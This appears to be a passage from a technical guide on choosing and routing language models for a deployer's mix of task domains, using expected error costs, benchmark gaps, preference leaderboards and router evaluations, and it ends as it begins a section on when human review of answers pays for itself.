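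## How should a deployer pick one model for its own mix of tasks?

Corrected confidence helps the insurer's staff judge a particular answer, but the insurer still has to choose the model that produces the answers. If it wants a single model for all its work, it can choose in five steps:

1. List the domains before looking at any scores.
2. Estimate each domain's share of the work from a random sample of real requests.
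3. Put a price on an error in each domain.
4. Measure every candidate's error rate in each domain.
5. Multiply share, price and error rate, add up the results over all domains, and pick the model with the lowest total.

The total is the expected cost of errors per request. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a fuller version that also counts running costs, waiting time and abstentions. Applied to each domain separately, it becomes

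$$\text{expected cost of model } m = \sum_d w_d\left(C_{m,d} + \lambda_L L_{m,d} + \lambda_{E,d}\, e_{m,d} + \lambda_{A,d}\, a_{m,d}\right)$$

Here $w_d$ is the domain's share of the work, $C$ the running cost of a request, $L$ the wait in seconds, $e$ the error rate and $a$ the abstention rate. The three $\lambda$s are prices in dollars. For example, the price of an error is the most the deployer would pay to avoid one.

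### An example with two domains

Suppose the insurer receives only two kinds of request, bug fixes (domain 1) and legal questions (domain 2). Two new candidates, again called A and B, cost the same to run and never abstain.

| | Domain 1: bug fixes | Domain 2: legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% |
| Model B | 85% | 82% |

Model A is 10 points better than Model B at bug fixes and 12 points worse at legal questions. If all errors are equally serious, and bug fixes make up a share $w$ of the work and legal questions the rest, A is the better choice when $10w > 12(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above 12/22 (about 54.5%).

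If a failed bug fix costs $20 and a wrong legal answer costs $100, the condition becomes $10w > 5 \times 12(1-w)$, and A's errors cost less only if bug fixes make up more than 60/70, or about 85.7%, of the work. At a share of 70%, A makes fewer errors, but they cost more in total.

| Per 1,000 requests, 70% of them bug fixes | Failed bug fixes | Wrong legal answers | All errors | Cost of errors |
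|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 | 90 | 125 | $9,700 |
| Model B | 105 | 54 | 159 | $7,500 |

The insurer may not know what a wrong legal answer costs, but if the models cost the same to run, the choice depends only on the ratio of the two error costs.

| Price of a legal error compared with a failed bug fix | Half | The same | Double | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins if bug fixes exceed | 37.5% | 54.5% | 70.6% | 85.7% | 92.3% |

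Zellinger and Thomson recommend such sensitivity tables when prices are uncertain, because the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices. If 70% of its tasks are bug fixes, the insurer only has to decide whether a legal error costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a failed bug fix.

### What does an error cost?

Zellinger and Thomson price a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. They assume that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that one in 100 is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

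$$P(\text{lawsuit} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{2/3 \times 1/100{,}000}{1/100} = \frac{1}{1{,}500}$$

This gives a price of $333. The paper also mentions $1,000, which does not follow from these inputs. The method counts only payouts, so an error that kills a patient whose family never sues would be priced at $0. The result also depends heavily on a guess about how common errors are. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price would fall to $67.

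The average cost of an error must include rare, very expensive ones. If 99 out of 100 wrong legal answers cost $50 each to fix and the other leads to a $10,000 settlement, the average is about $150, three times the usual cost.

Running costs usually matter less than the cost of errors. Zellinger and Thomson compared models on difficult mathematics questions, including "reasoning" models, which work at length before answering. The reasoning models were worth their extra running cost once an error cost more than one cent. If a minute of waiting also cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per error. They conclude that companies should usually deploy the most powerful model available. That advice is clear in a single domain, but neither A nor B is more powerful in both of the insurer's domains. The argument for paying for accuracy still applies, though. Even if B cost 50 cents more per request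 than A, the extra $500 per 1,000 requests would be well below the $2,200 that B saves in error costs.

When models differ in how often they decline to answer, the choice between them depends partly on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Models C and D were equally accurate on 1,000 legal questions, but D abstained on 270 that C got wrong, so D is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more harm than an abstention. Relative to a correct answer, an error on the Omniscience Index loses exactly twice as many points as an abstention. An insurer that has a lawyer take over after an abstention might consider an error at least ten times as bad.

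### Shares and error rates from real requests

Published indexes for single fields, such as the legal and medical ones from Artificial Analysis, are a poor substitute for these steps because they don't weight questions by how much harm a mistake would do. Questions about lethal doses may be rare in medical work, yet wrong answers to them may still account for most of the expected harm.

The insurer can estimate its mix of tasks better from its own records, and a few hundred requests are often enough. If 60% of a random sample of 400 requests are bug fixes, the true share is probably between 55% and 65%, a range just above A's threshold of 54.5% for equal prices. The same result from a sample of 200 would leave the choice open, because the wider range would include the threshold. Past requests can understate the share of legal questions if staff stopped asking the old system about law because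 its answers were bad.

The threshold also depends on error rates, which are uncertain. If Model A's true legal score were 74% instead of 70%, A would be the better choice with only 44% bug fixes in the mix. A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish those two scores.

The test should use the insurer's own requests in their original wording. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote short programming tasks in the style of different users, such as beginners or researchers. GPT-5.1 did poorly against its rival on the original prompts when judged by what beginners and intermediate users want, but its win rate rose sharply when the prompts were rewritten in those users' style. Generic rewrites did not have this effect. A test with tidy benchmark prompts can therefore favour a model that the insurer's staff would not prefer. The win rates measure how well the answers suit a user, so they don't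 show that a different model would be correct more often.

### Minimum standards and the worst domain

When models are compared by expected cost, a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. A deployer that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum standard for every domain and compare costs only among the models that meet it. With a minimum of 80%, only Model B passes, whatever the task mix. With 65%, both pass, and the insurer chooses the one with the lower expected cost. With 90%, neither passes, and the insurer must keep at least some of the work away from both.

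A minimum standard makes sense if a law or contract requires one, or if the people who suffer from the errors get nothing in return. A patient who receives a wrong dose gains nothing from better bug fixes, even if they lower the average cost. The rule's weakness is that it fails a model with 79% and passes one with 81%, although a test of ordinary size can't distinguish them. Model B's 82% on 100 legal questions would have a margin of error of 7.5 points, so its true accuracy might be below the standard.

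Some benchmarks apply a similar rule to each task. In the workflow test AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero points if the model breaks a rule it had to follow, however much of the work it completed. The benchmark then averages the task scores, so a model that often breaks rules can still come first if it does well on the other tasks.

Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, choosing the cheapest system that stays under an error cap gives the same result as minimising expected cost at some price per error. An insurer that insists on an error rate below 5% has therefore indirectly set a price per error, even if it can't name one. The conditions suit a system with finely adjustable settings better than a choice among a few models. Suppose three models cost $0.10, $0.90 and $1.00 per request and have error rates of 20%, 18% and 5%. A deployer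 with a 19% cap would choose the $0.90 model, which doesn't minimise expected cost at any price per error. It beats the $0.10 model only if an error costs more than $40, but the $1.00 model beats it once an error costs more than about 77 cents.

A stricter rule is to choose the model with the highest score in its worst domain. Model B is again the choice, with 82% against 70%. Whatever the task mix, a model's accuracy cannot fall below its worst-domain score, so the rule is defensible when the insurer cannot predict its mix or when fraudsters might look for the kind of question the system handles worst.

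When the mix is known, the rule can select the model that makes more errors overall. If 99% of requests were bug fixes, Model B would make about 150 errors per 1,000 requests and Model A about 53, yet the rule would still select B. The rule also gives too much influence to a domain that is hard for every model. If the insurer added a third domain in which A scored 41% and B 40%, that one-point lead would be enough for the rule to select A.

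Most deployers know roughly what their mix of tasks will be. If bug fixes will make up between 40% and 70% of the work and all errors are equally serious, A will be right 80% to 87.5% of the time and B 83.2% to 84.1%. B's lowest accuracy is higher than A's, but neither model can fall more than 3.4 points behind the other, so the insurer could reasonably choose whichever costs less to run.

### Models that nobody tested in a domain

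These rules need a result for every model in every domain, but public data have many gaps. Raschka (2026) adds the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to an online gallery of model architectures. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total for the current version of the index. A published total can also be an estimate, which Artificial Analysis shows until it has run its own test.

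A composite score can hide such gaps. Suppose Model K scores 92% on bug fixes, but nobody has tested it on legal questions, and the insurer's work is half bug fixes and half law. Averaging the available results gives K 92%, ahead of B with 83.5% and A with 82.5%, because K's average leaves out the harder test. Counting the missing result as zero gives K 46%, as if it could not answer any legal question. Raschka avoids both mistakes in the gallery's category scores by marking a whole category "N/A" when an input is missing and counting only a real zero as zero.

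*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had handled missing results by dropping the incomplete models or skipping the incomplete tasks. Both can bias a ranking. The paper instead proposes using every complete ranking that fits the known results. If A beat B on a test that K never took, K could be first, second or last, so K ranks above A in one of the three cases and above B in two. The method adds up these shares over all tests and ranks the models by the totals. This places an untested model near the middle, which is a fair assumption for an overall ranking but gives the insurer no information about K's legal skill.

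The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model's estimated general capability to fill in for missing benchmark scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, and publishes a 90% interval for its capability. The interval covers only uncertainty about general capability, so a model with a narrow interval can still be surprisingly bad in a particular domain, such as law.

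Missing scores may also be a warning sign, because developers can choose which results they publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' reports may contain only flattering results, so it adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. If a vendor reports scores in coding and medicine but not in law, the insurer should suspect that the legal score was poor.

The best response to a missing score is to calculate what it would have to be. With half the work in each domain, Model K needs 75% on legal questions to match Model B. If K's other results make that score plausible, a legal test is worth running. Under a minimum standard, K fails until someone has tested it on legal questions.

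### Rankings that users can reweight

Because Arena's rankings change with topic and language, several research teams have built tools that replace its single ranking with one for a particular user. *Who Defines "Best"?* describes an interface, built on the Arena votes, that re-ranks the models as users select topics, exclude subtopics and double the weight of those that matter most. Users can also open the prompts behind any result to see whether those prompts resemble their own.

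Ten practitioners, including engineers, a credit analyst and a security consultant, each used the interface in a 45-minute session to choose one of ten models for a realistic purpose. One expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the selected topics. Another ignored a 100% win rate for Kimi because it came from very few votes. The participant who had noticed minimax's weakness at comparing decimals gave it little weight, reasoning that students could manage such comparisons themselves.

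The study shows that practitioners can use such a tool and notice small samples without prompting. It doesn't establish whether they choose better models with it, because it had no comparison group and didn't test the chosen models on the intended work. Users who choose their own topics can also easily adjust the weights until a favourite comes first. The interface calculates everything from win rates, so it measures only preference. Its designers suggest adding correctness for topics such as mathematics.

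*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a way to rank models without sorting requests by topic. A program trained on votes predicts, for each prompt, how likely each model is to beat each of the others. The method averages these predictions over a company's past requests and fits a new Bradley–Terry rating to the averages. The insurer could get a ranking for its own task mix this way, but the ranking would show which answers people would probably prefer, which is useful for drafting letters and much less useful for checking doses.

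### Short lists for users who disagree

Even within one company, people may want different models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and found that the overall ranking did not reflect what most of them preferred. Each user cast few votes compared with the whole platform, so chance probably explains some of this disagreement. But the topics and writing style of a user's prompts helped predict that user's ranking, which chance alone would not explain.

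Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, look for a single ranking that leaves no large group out. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. A Bradley–Terry ranking puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so a minority user who tries the top three sees only their three least favourite models. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population that produces the same results for every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is among the top three, so nobody can detect the problem from pooled votes alone.

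Their fairness condition requires that, for any model outside the top $k$, no more than $1/k$ of users prefer it to every model in the top $k$. The top three in the example violate this condition, because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three and the limit is a third. Replacing *c* with *f* fixes this. Their algorithm finds lists that meet the condition by picking a few models that suit many users, setting those users aside, and repeating the process with the rest.

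The proven guarantee is much weaker than the condition, because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16 times the limit for a set of models and 64 times for a full ranking. For a set of ten models, that would be 160% of users, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In simulations with 20 models, the algorithms met the original condition for every list length, while Bradley–Terry rankings violated it for some lists of four or five models. The simulated users were clustered by Arena's prompt categories, which may divide them more neatly than real disagreement does. The method also has to choose which models each user compares, so it can't use votes that Arena has already collected.

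Pluralistic leaderboards also measure preference. They cannot help the insurer choose a single model, because a list of one can meet the condition even if every user prefers some other model. They are useful for drawing up a short list of models to test.

Moondra and colleagues build short lists of models with a *greedy* algorithm. It first picks the model that satisfies the most users, then repeatedly adds the one that satisfies the most remaining users, until enough are satisfied. Suppose Model X satisfies 50 of 100 users, Y satisfies 45 and Z satisfies 30. If X also satisfies 40 of Y's users but none of Z's, the two most popular models together satisfy only 55 users, while the greedy algorithm picks X and Z, which satisfy 80.

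Arena voters compare only two models at a time, so Moondra and colleagues had to infer what each voter would think of the others. They did this using their rankings for groups of votes, split by language and task, and gave more weight to rankings that fit the voter's actual choice. A model covers a vote if it has at least an 80% chance of being as good as the winner. By this measure, six models chosen with the greedy method cover 61% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six of the global ranking. The six models from another method, which searches for the smallest sufficient set of rankings, cover 39%.

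The advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because coverage seems to be measured differently for each method. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both the global list and the list with 39% coverage, but on its own it covers 10.6% of votes in one and 16.2% in the other. These figures should match, since the model and the votes are the same. Many of the underlying group rankings are also based on too few votes to be reliable.

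These lists are also based on preference, but the greedy algorithm would work just as well with correctness. The insurer could replace the votes with its own marked requests and count a request as covered if at least one model on the list answers it correctly. Coverage would still overstate how often the staff get correct answers, unless each request reached a model that answers it correctly.

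## When is it worth sending different domains to different models?

If an insurer's best model for bug fixes differs from its best model for law, it can use both with a *router*, a program that assigns each request to a model. With the two candidates from the previous example, the router would send bug fixes to Model A, which gets 95% of them right, and legal questions to Model B, which gets 82% right. If requests are split evenly between the two domains, (95 + 82) / 2 = 88.5% of the answers are right. Model B, the better single model for that mix, gets 83.5%, so routing gains 5 percentage points.

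For any number of models and domains, with $w_d$ the share of domain $d$ and $s_{m,d}$ the score of model $m$ there,

$$\text{routing gain} = \sum_d w_d \max_m s_{m,d} \;-\; \max_m \sum_d w_d\, s_{m,d}$$

Sending each domain to its best model never does worse than using one model for all of them, because no model beats a domain's best model in that domain. The gain is zero if one model is best in every domain.

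### What reduces the gain

The formula assumes a router that makes no mistakes. Sending a bug fix to Model B lowers its chance of success by 10 points, and sending a legal question to Model A lowers it by 12. With an even mix, the average loss is 11 points, so misrouting 10% of requests lowers the overall success rate by 1.1 points, and the 5-point gain from routing disappears when about 45% are misrouted. There is less room for error when one kind of request dominates the mix.

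| Share of bug fixes | Best single model | Perfect routing | Gain | Misrouting that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B, 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.0 points | 17% |
| 50% | B, 83.5% | 88.5% | 5.0 | 45% |
| 70% | A, 87.5% | 91.1% | 3.6 | 34% |
| 90% | A, 92.5% | 93.7% | 1.2 | 12% |

Routing helps most when the two models are about equally good on the deployer's overall mix of requests. If 90% of requests are bug fixes, a router that misroutes one request in eight does more harm than good.

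Unequal error costs shrink the margin further. Suppose again that a failed bug fix costs $20 and a wrong legal answer $100. With an even mix of the two, errors cost $10,500 per 1,000 requests if Model B handles everything, and $9,500 with perfect routing. But a misrouted legal question costs $12 on average and a misrouted bug fix only $2. Misrouting 10% of each loses $700 of the $1,000 gained, and misrouting about 14% loses all of it. The insurer should send unclear requests to Model B. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, notes that most routing methods combine errors and running costs into one score, which can't distinguish a misrouting that is expensive but safe from one that is cheap but gives a wrong answer.

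The measured domain leads are probably too large, because picking the higher scorer in each domain favors models that got lucky there (the winner's curse). Suppose two models are both 85% accurate in all of ten domains, and each answers a separate set of 100 questions per domain. Using each domain's winner would seem to gain about 1.4 points over using the overall winner everywhere, although the true gain is zero. In the insurer's case, if only half of the difference between each domain's gap and the overall gap is real, Model A leads by 4.5 points in bug fixes instead of 10, and the routing gain falls from 5 points to 2.25.

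Finally, a second model means a second contract, a second security review and twice as many tests. If this costs $60,000 a year and routing gains $300 per 1,000 requests after 10% misrouting, the second model pays for itself only above 200,000 requests a year. The work also recurs, because the leading model changes every few months. *Breaking the Tie* (2026), which proposes a router based on clusters of similar requests, acknowledges that adding a new model means re-evaluating the router's scores. Routing can also weaken security. According to the survey, results on one benchmark showed that routers based on categories can send attempts to break a model's safety rules to weaker, less safe models.

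### How routers work

The simplest router is a fixed table that assigns each domain to one model. If lawyers and programmers use different applications, each application can call its own model and nobody has to sort the requests. Otherwise, a program must recognise each request's domain. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, the vLLM Semantic Router. A small language model sorts each request into one of the deployer's categories, and the router picks the model with the highest measured accuracy in that category.

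A nearest-neighbour router needs no named domains. It turns each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. For each new request, it finds the most similar past requests, perhaps 25 of them, and picks the model that answered the most of them correctly. A variant called Avengers sorts past requests into 64 clusters and picks the model that did best in the cluster nearest the new request.

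Learned routers predict how likely each model is to answer a particular request correctly. With $\hat p_m$ as this prediction, $\hat c_m$ as the expected running cost and $\lambda$ as the weight on cost, the router picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat p_m - \lambda\, \hat c_m$$

The weight $\lambda$ is one divided by the price of an error. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance of success for 1 cent and a stronger one has a 90% chance for 10 cents. The extra 10 percentage points cost 9 cents, so the stronger model is worth using if an error costs more than 90 cents. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) trains a router to predict this difference between models from human-readable features of the request, such as its task type, difficulty and need for background knowledge.

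A confidence-based router uses signals from inside a model. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run each request through a small model and use that model's internal activity to estimate whether it can answer alone. If not, a larger model answers. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) use the internal activity of an open model to predict whether other models, including closed ones, will succeed.

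A *cascade* lets a cheaper model answer first and passes the request to a stronger model only if the answer fails a check. Suppose the cheaper model costs 1 cent per request and gets 800 of 1,000 right. The check flags 150 of its 200 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 80 right ones. The stronger model answers these 230 requests for 10 cents each and gets 175 right. The cascade produces 720 + 175 = 895 right answers for $33, while the stronger model alone might produce 900 for $100. But 50 wrong answers pass the check, and the flagged requests take longer because two models answer in turn. Cascades therefore suit bug fixes, which can be checked cheaply by running the software's tests, better than legal questions, where a convincing false answer may pass.

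Many routers try to send the hardest requests to the strongest model, but this does not produce the most right answers. In the model of ability and difficulty that Wang and colleagues use, the stronger model's advantage on a question of difficulty $d$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-d)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-d)}}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' abilities. With abilities of 2 and 0, the advantage is 46 points at a difficulty of 1, halfway between them, but only 10 points at a difficulty of 4, where both models usually fail. The data agree. When Wang and colleagues moved a fifth of their questions from a weak model to a strong one, choosing the second-hardest fifth gave 6 points more accuracy than choosing the hardest.

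### Gains on a shared benchmark

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routers in *LLMRouterBench*. Half of the benchmark covers 20 small models on 15 datasets, and the other half covers 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10 datasets. They trained the routers that needed it on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this with five different splits. An *oracle router*, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, gives the upper limit.

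| Average accuracy over datasets | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle router | 91.6% | 85.7% |

A version of Avengers was the best router in each half, scoring 3.9 points higher than the best small model in one and 2.6 points higher than GPT-5 in the other. Li and colleagues report the second gain as 4%, relative to GPT-5's score. Several routers did worse than the best single model. Among the flagships, HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, two well-known methods that choose between a cheap and a strong model, reached only 57.6% and 59.7%.

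A fixed table with one model per dataset would have beaten every router in both halves. The table has an unfair advantage, because it is given the dataset each question comes from and its models are chosen using the test results. The best routers still come close to it, so most of their gain probably comes from coarse differences between domains. In support of this, replacing the embedding program with much weaker ones lowered Avengers' score on the small models by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

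GPT-5 was the best flagship on seven of the ten datasets, and the router did slightly worse than GPT-5 alone on all seven. The router more than made up for this on the other three, and about 70% of its total gain came from one of them, SWE-Bench. GPT-5 solved 16.7% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench and the router solved 35.2%, mostly by sending them to a better model, as a fixed table would. A developer would have gained 1.9 points with a two-line table that assigned such tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and everything else to GPT-5.

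Within a domain, routers often fail to find the few models that can answer a hard question. For each of 410 test questions, at most three of the 20 small models could answer correctly, and the two routers that Li and colleagues examined got only 23% to 25% of these questions right. That beats a random choice, which would get at most 15%, but it misses most of the possible gain.

Some of that possible gain isn't achievable, however, because the oracle router also gets credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the best small model scored 59% and the oracle router scored 97%. No router could reach 97%, because it can't tell from the question which model will guess correctly. The gap between a router and the oracle is therefore a poor estimate of how much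 routers can improve.

### Routers that send nearly everything to one model

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers, three of them commercial, on 8,400 questions in nine broad domains. Most routers came close to the cost and accuracy of their own strongest model, which suggests they sent it most requests. Two did better, cutting cost by about 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. One roughly matched the accuracy of its strongest model but cost almost four times as much. Each router chose from its own set of models, so the results reflect the models as well as the routers. All of these models are now old.

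The study also found that typing errors or a change of wording often made a router pick a different model, so two employees with the same question could get answers of different quality. Most routers added less than a tenth of a second of delay, though two that depended on an outside embedding service added much more.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) examines why routers settle on the most expensive model, using RouterBench, an older collection of results from 11 models. As the permitted cost per request rose, several routers sent nearly everything to GPT-4, while an oracle router that breaks ties in favour of the cheaper model used GPT-4 for under 20% of requests. For 95% of requests, some models gave equally good answers at different prices.

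To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into the model's average score over all requests and a part that varies with the request. One router chose the more expensive of two equally good models 98% of the time. When it used only the part that varies, it chose the more expensive model about half the time, as expected by chance. The router had mainly learned which model was better on average. Lai and colleagues propose training a router to favour the cheaper model only when both are about equally good.

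Using the strongest model for everything may be reasonable. The oracle router has advance information about when the cheaper model's answer will be right. A real router doesn't, so it risks errors that may cost far more than the cheaper model saves. Lai and colleagues also found that removing the average scores often led to worse answers.

A router can also end up sending nearly every request to the weakest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports on three versions of a router that almost always chose the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. That was the right choice for 79% of the test requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so a router could score 79% without learning to tell requests apart. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same routing produced 39% correct answers, although at least one of the available models could answer about 83% of the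 questions. An insurer that trained a router on its everyday letters could get similarly poor results on its medical files.

### Using a router in a new domain

Varshney and colleagues measured how well routers perform on subjects missing from their training. They trained routers on 4,722 science, engineering and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, then tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. For comparison, they trained the same routers on a mix that included those subjects.

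| Router | Trained on science only | Trained on the full mix | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 85.4% | 85.8% | −0.4 |
| Internal activity of other models | 88.2% | 88.9% | −0.7 |
| Matrix factorisation, a learned router | 81.9% | 86.0% | −4.1 |
| GraphRouter, another learned router | 85.6% | 91.3% | −5.7 |

The two smallest losses don't prove that the routers learned something useful about the new subjects, because a router that always picked the same strong model would lose nothing in this test. In a harder test, Varshney and colleagues left all questions from Humanity's Last Exam out of the training and tested only on those. The router based on internal activity then lost 11.4 points.

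Wu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the router separated requests that a small model could answer from those it couldn't. When trained only on everyday instructions, the router scored 72% on other everyday instructions but 49%, no better than chance, on both mathematics and MMLU. Adding mathematics to the training data raised the mathematics score to 66% but left MMLU at 51%. The MMLU score improved only when MMLU questions were added, which raised it to 68%. Even after all this training, the router scored just 58% to 59% on the humanities and social sciences in MMLU-Pro, compared with 65% on science and engineering.

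A learned router therefore needs marked answers from every domain it will serve. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 1,000 examples per dataset were too few, and 8,000 worked little better than 4,000. Having lawyers mark 4,000 answers could easily cost the insurer more than routing would save.

### Better answers or lower costs

Routing can raise accuracy, lower running costs or do a little of both, and reports often mix these results. The table separates them and compares accuracy with that of the best single model in each case.

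| Source | Models | Gain in accuracy | Saving in running cost | Saving compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Gupta | 11 older models, led by GPT-4 | 3.1 points | 66% | Best model |
| Li and colleagues, most accurate setting | 13 flagships from 2025 | 2.6 | 2% | Best model |
| Li and colleagues, cheapest setting that matches GPT-5 | The same | About 0 | 32% | Best model |
| Varshney and colleagues | 11 flagships from 2025 | 10.9 | 74% | Most expensive model |
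| Varshney and colleagues | 9 large and small models, early 2026 | 1.2 | 29% | Most expensive model |

Li and colleagues' router delivered either better answers than GPT-5 at about the same cost or equally good answers for a third less, but not both benefits in full. Varshney and colleagues report larger savings, but they compare against the most expensive model, which isn't necessarily the best. In Li and colleagues' data, using GPT-5 for everything was more accurate than using Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost 45% less.

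The gain of 10.9 points also calls for caution because it comes largely from the same data in which Li and colleagues found a gain of 2.6 points. The new router may be better, but GraphRouter, which both teams tested, also gained 4.4 points in Varshney and colleagues' version, compared with 1.8 in Li and colleagues'. So part of the difference must come from the choice of models and questions. On the newer models from early 2026, the gain was only 1.2 points, and four of the six routers did worse than the best single model. All nine models had answered more than half of these questions correctly, which left less room for a router to improve the results.

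For the insurer, the gain in accuracy matters more than the savings. Saving 30% on 10-cent requests comes to $30 per 1,000 requests, less than the cost of a single wrong legal answer. The savings can matter more for a company that sorts millions of harmless messages, where an error costs a cent or less.

### Commercial routers in 2026

Routing became a mainstream feature in August 2025, when OpenAI built it into GPT-5. Several companies now sell routers that choose among many developers' models. On 25 and 26 August 2026, Wang and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs tested six products in 14 settings, using 800 questions from eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work.

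Each router was compared with a simple baseline that sends a fixed share of requests, chosen at random, to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash. The share is set so that the baseline's total cost matches the router's.

| Product | How it picks a model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 requests | Difference from random mixing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, six settings | Most popular model for the task type in the past week | 72.5–79.8% | $10–69 | −8.8 to −2.0 |
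| Microsoft Azure, two settings | Predicted quality of the answer | 72.8–79.3% | $16–52 | −8.4 and −2.2 |
| Not Diamond, two settings | Predicted quality and cost | 72.5–77.2% | $23–27 | −8.8 and −4.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Best model for each category | 80.9% | $69 | −1.0 |
| Nadir, two settings | Predicted quality and cost, among two or three Claude models | 80.6–81.1% | $115–120 | −1.8 and −1.4 |
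| OrcaRouter | Learns from results during use | 71.0% | $29 | −10.5 |

No product beat random mixing, mainly because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Only the vLLM Semantic Router's deficit was small enough to be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues had given that router results from their own training questions. The mixing results imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash alone would have scored about 81% for less than $10 per 1,000 requests. None of the products was clearly more accurate than that, including OrcaRouter, which spread the questions over 96 models.

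The comparison somewhat favours random mixing, because it used two models that Wang and colleagues had picked for their strong results. But no router beat random mixing even when they limited the mix to models that the router could also use. Their own router, built to avoid the faults they had found, did no better than random mixing either, so it is less likely that they designed the test to promote it. A more serious limitation is that all the questions were in English and came from public benchmarks, so the products might do better on customers' real requests.

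The study doesn't cover some kinds of products. Cursor and Factory choose a model at each step of a coding session, where switching costs extra because the new model must process the whole conversation again. Amazon's router offered only outdated models, and Sakana Fugu doesn't reveal which model it picks.

Wang and colleagues also looked for specialised skills among their 26 models. Adding up to eight such skills to general ability only slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. This is evidence against using a large set of models, but weaker evidence against using two flagships for two domains. Specialisation can still matter among the best models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and it does between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

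### One model, a table or a learned router

One model is enough if it is at or near the top in every domain the deployer needs, or if one domain makes up nearly all the work. It is also the better choice when there are too few requests to justify testing and securing a second model. If another model's lead in a domain disappears on new questions, that lead is not a reason to add it.

A fixed table is worthwhile when two models have clear and opposite leads and requests arrive already sorted. The insurer is in this position because its lawyers and programmers work in different departments with different software. Almost no requests would be misrouted, and even the reduced gain of 2.25 points would mean about 22 fewer errors per 1,000 requests. At $20 per failed bug fix, that would save roughly $450, so a second model costing $60,000 a year would pay for itself above about 130,000 requests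 a year. When a new model comes out, the insurer can test it in each domain and change a single line of the table.

A learned router makes sense only when the deployer has a large stream of unsorted requests and the models differ greatly in price or have strengths that vary within a domain. The deployer also needs thousands of graded answers to requests like its own, and has to renew them as models and requests change. If answers can be checked cheaply and reliably, as many bug fixes can, a cascade may save as much with less training data.

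Before adopting a router, the deployer should test it on marked requests that were not used to train it. The router should beat the best single model, a fixed table, and random mixing of two good models at the same cost. Confirming a 3-point gain takes about 1,000 marked requests, and many of the gains in these studies were smaller.

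## How should domain error rates decide how much humans check?

Even the best choice of models leaves some errors, so the insurer must also decide which answers a person should check before anyone acts on them. Reviewing every answer is expensive, and most of the money goes to confirming correct answers. The right amount of checking depends on how often the model errs in a domain, how much an error costs there, and how many of the errors a reviewer would notice.

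### When a review pays for itself

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed programs that sort inputs into classes and can reject an uncertain case instead of guessing. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of $c$, Chow's rule is to answer only when the most likely class has a probability above $1 - c$. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the program should answer only when that probability is above 80%. The version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection penalty vary from case to case, which allows a different threshold for each domain.

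Chow's rule treats a rejected case as settled. A lawyer who reviews an AI model's answer may still miss the mistake, so the insurer's version needs one more quantity. Let $e$ be the error rate, $K$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review, now in dollars, and $r$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The expected cost of an answer is then

$$\text{without review: } eK \qquad\qquad \text{with review: } c + (1-r)\,eK$$

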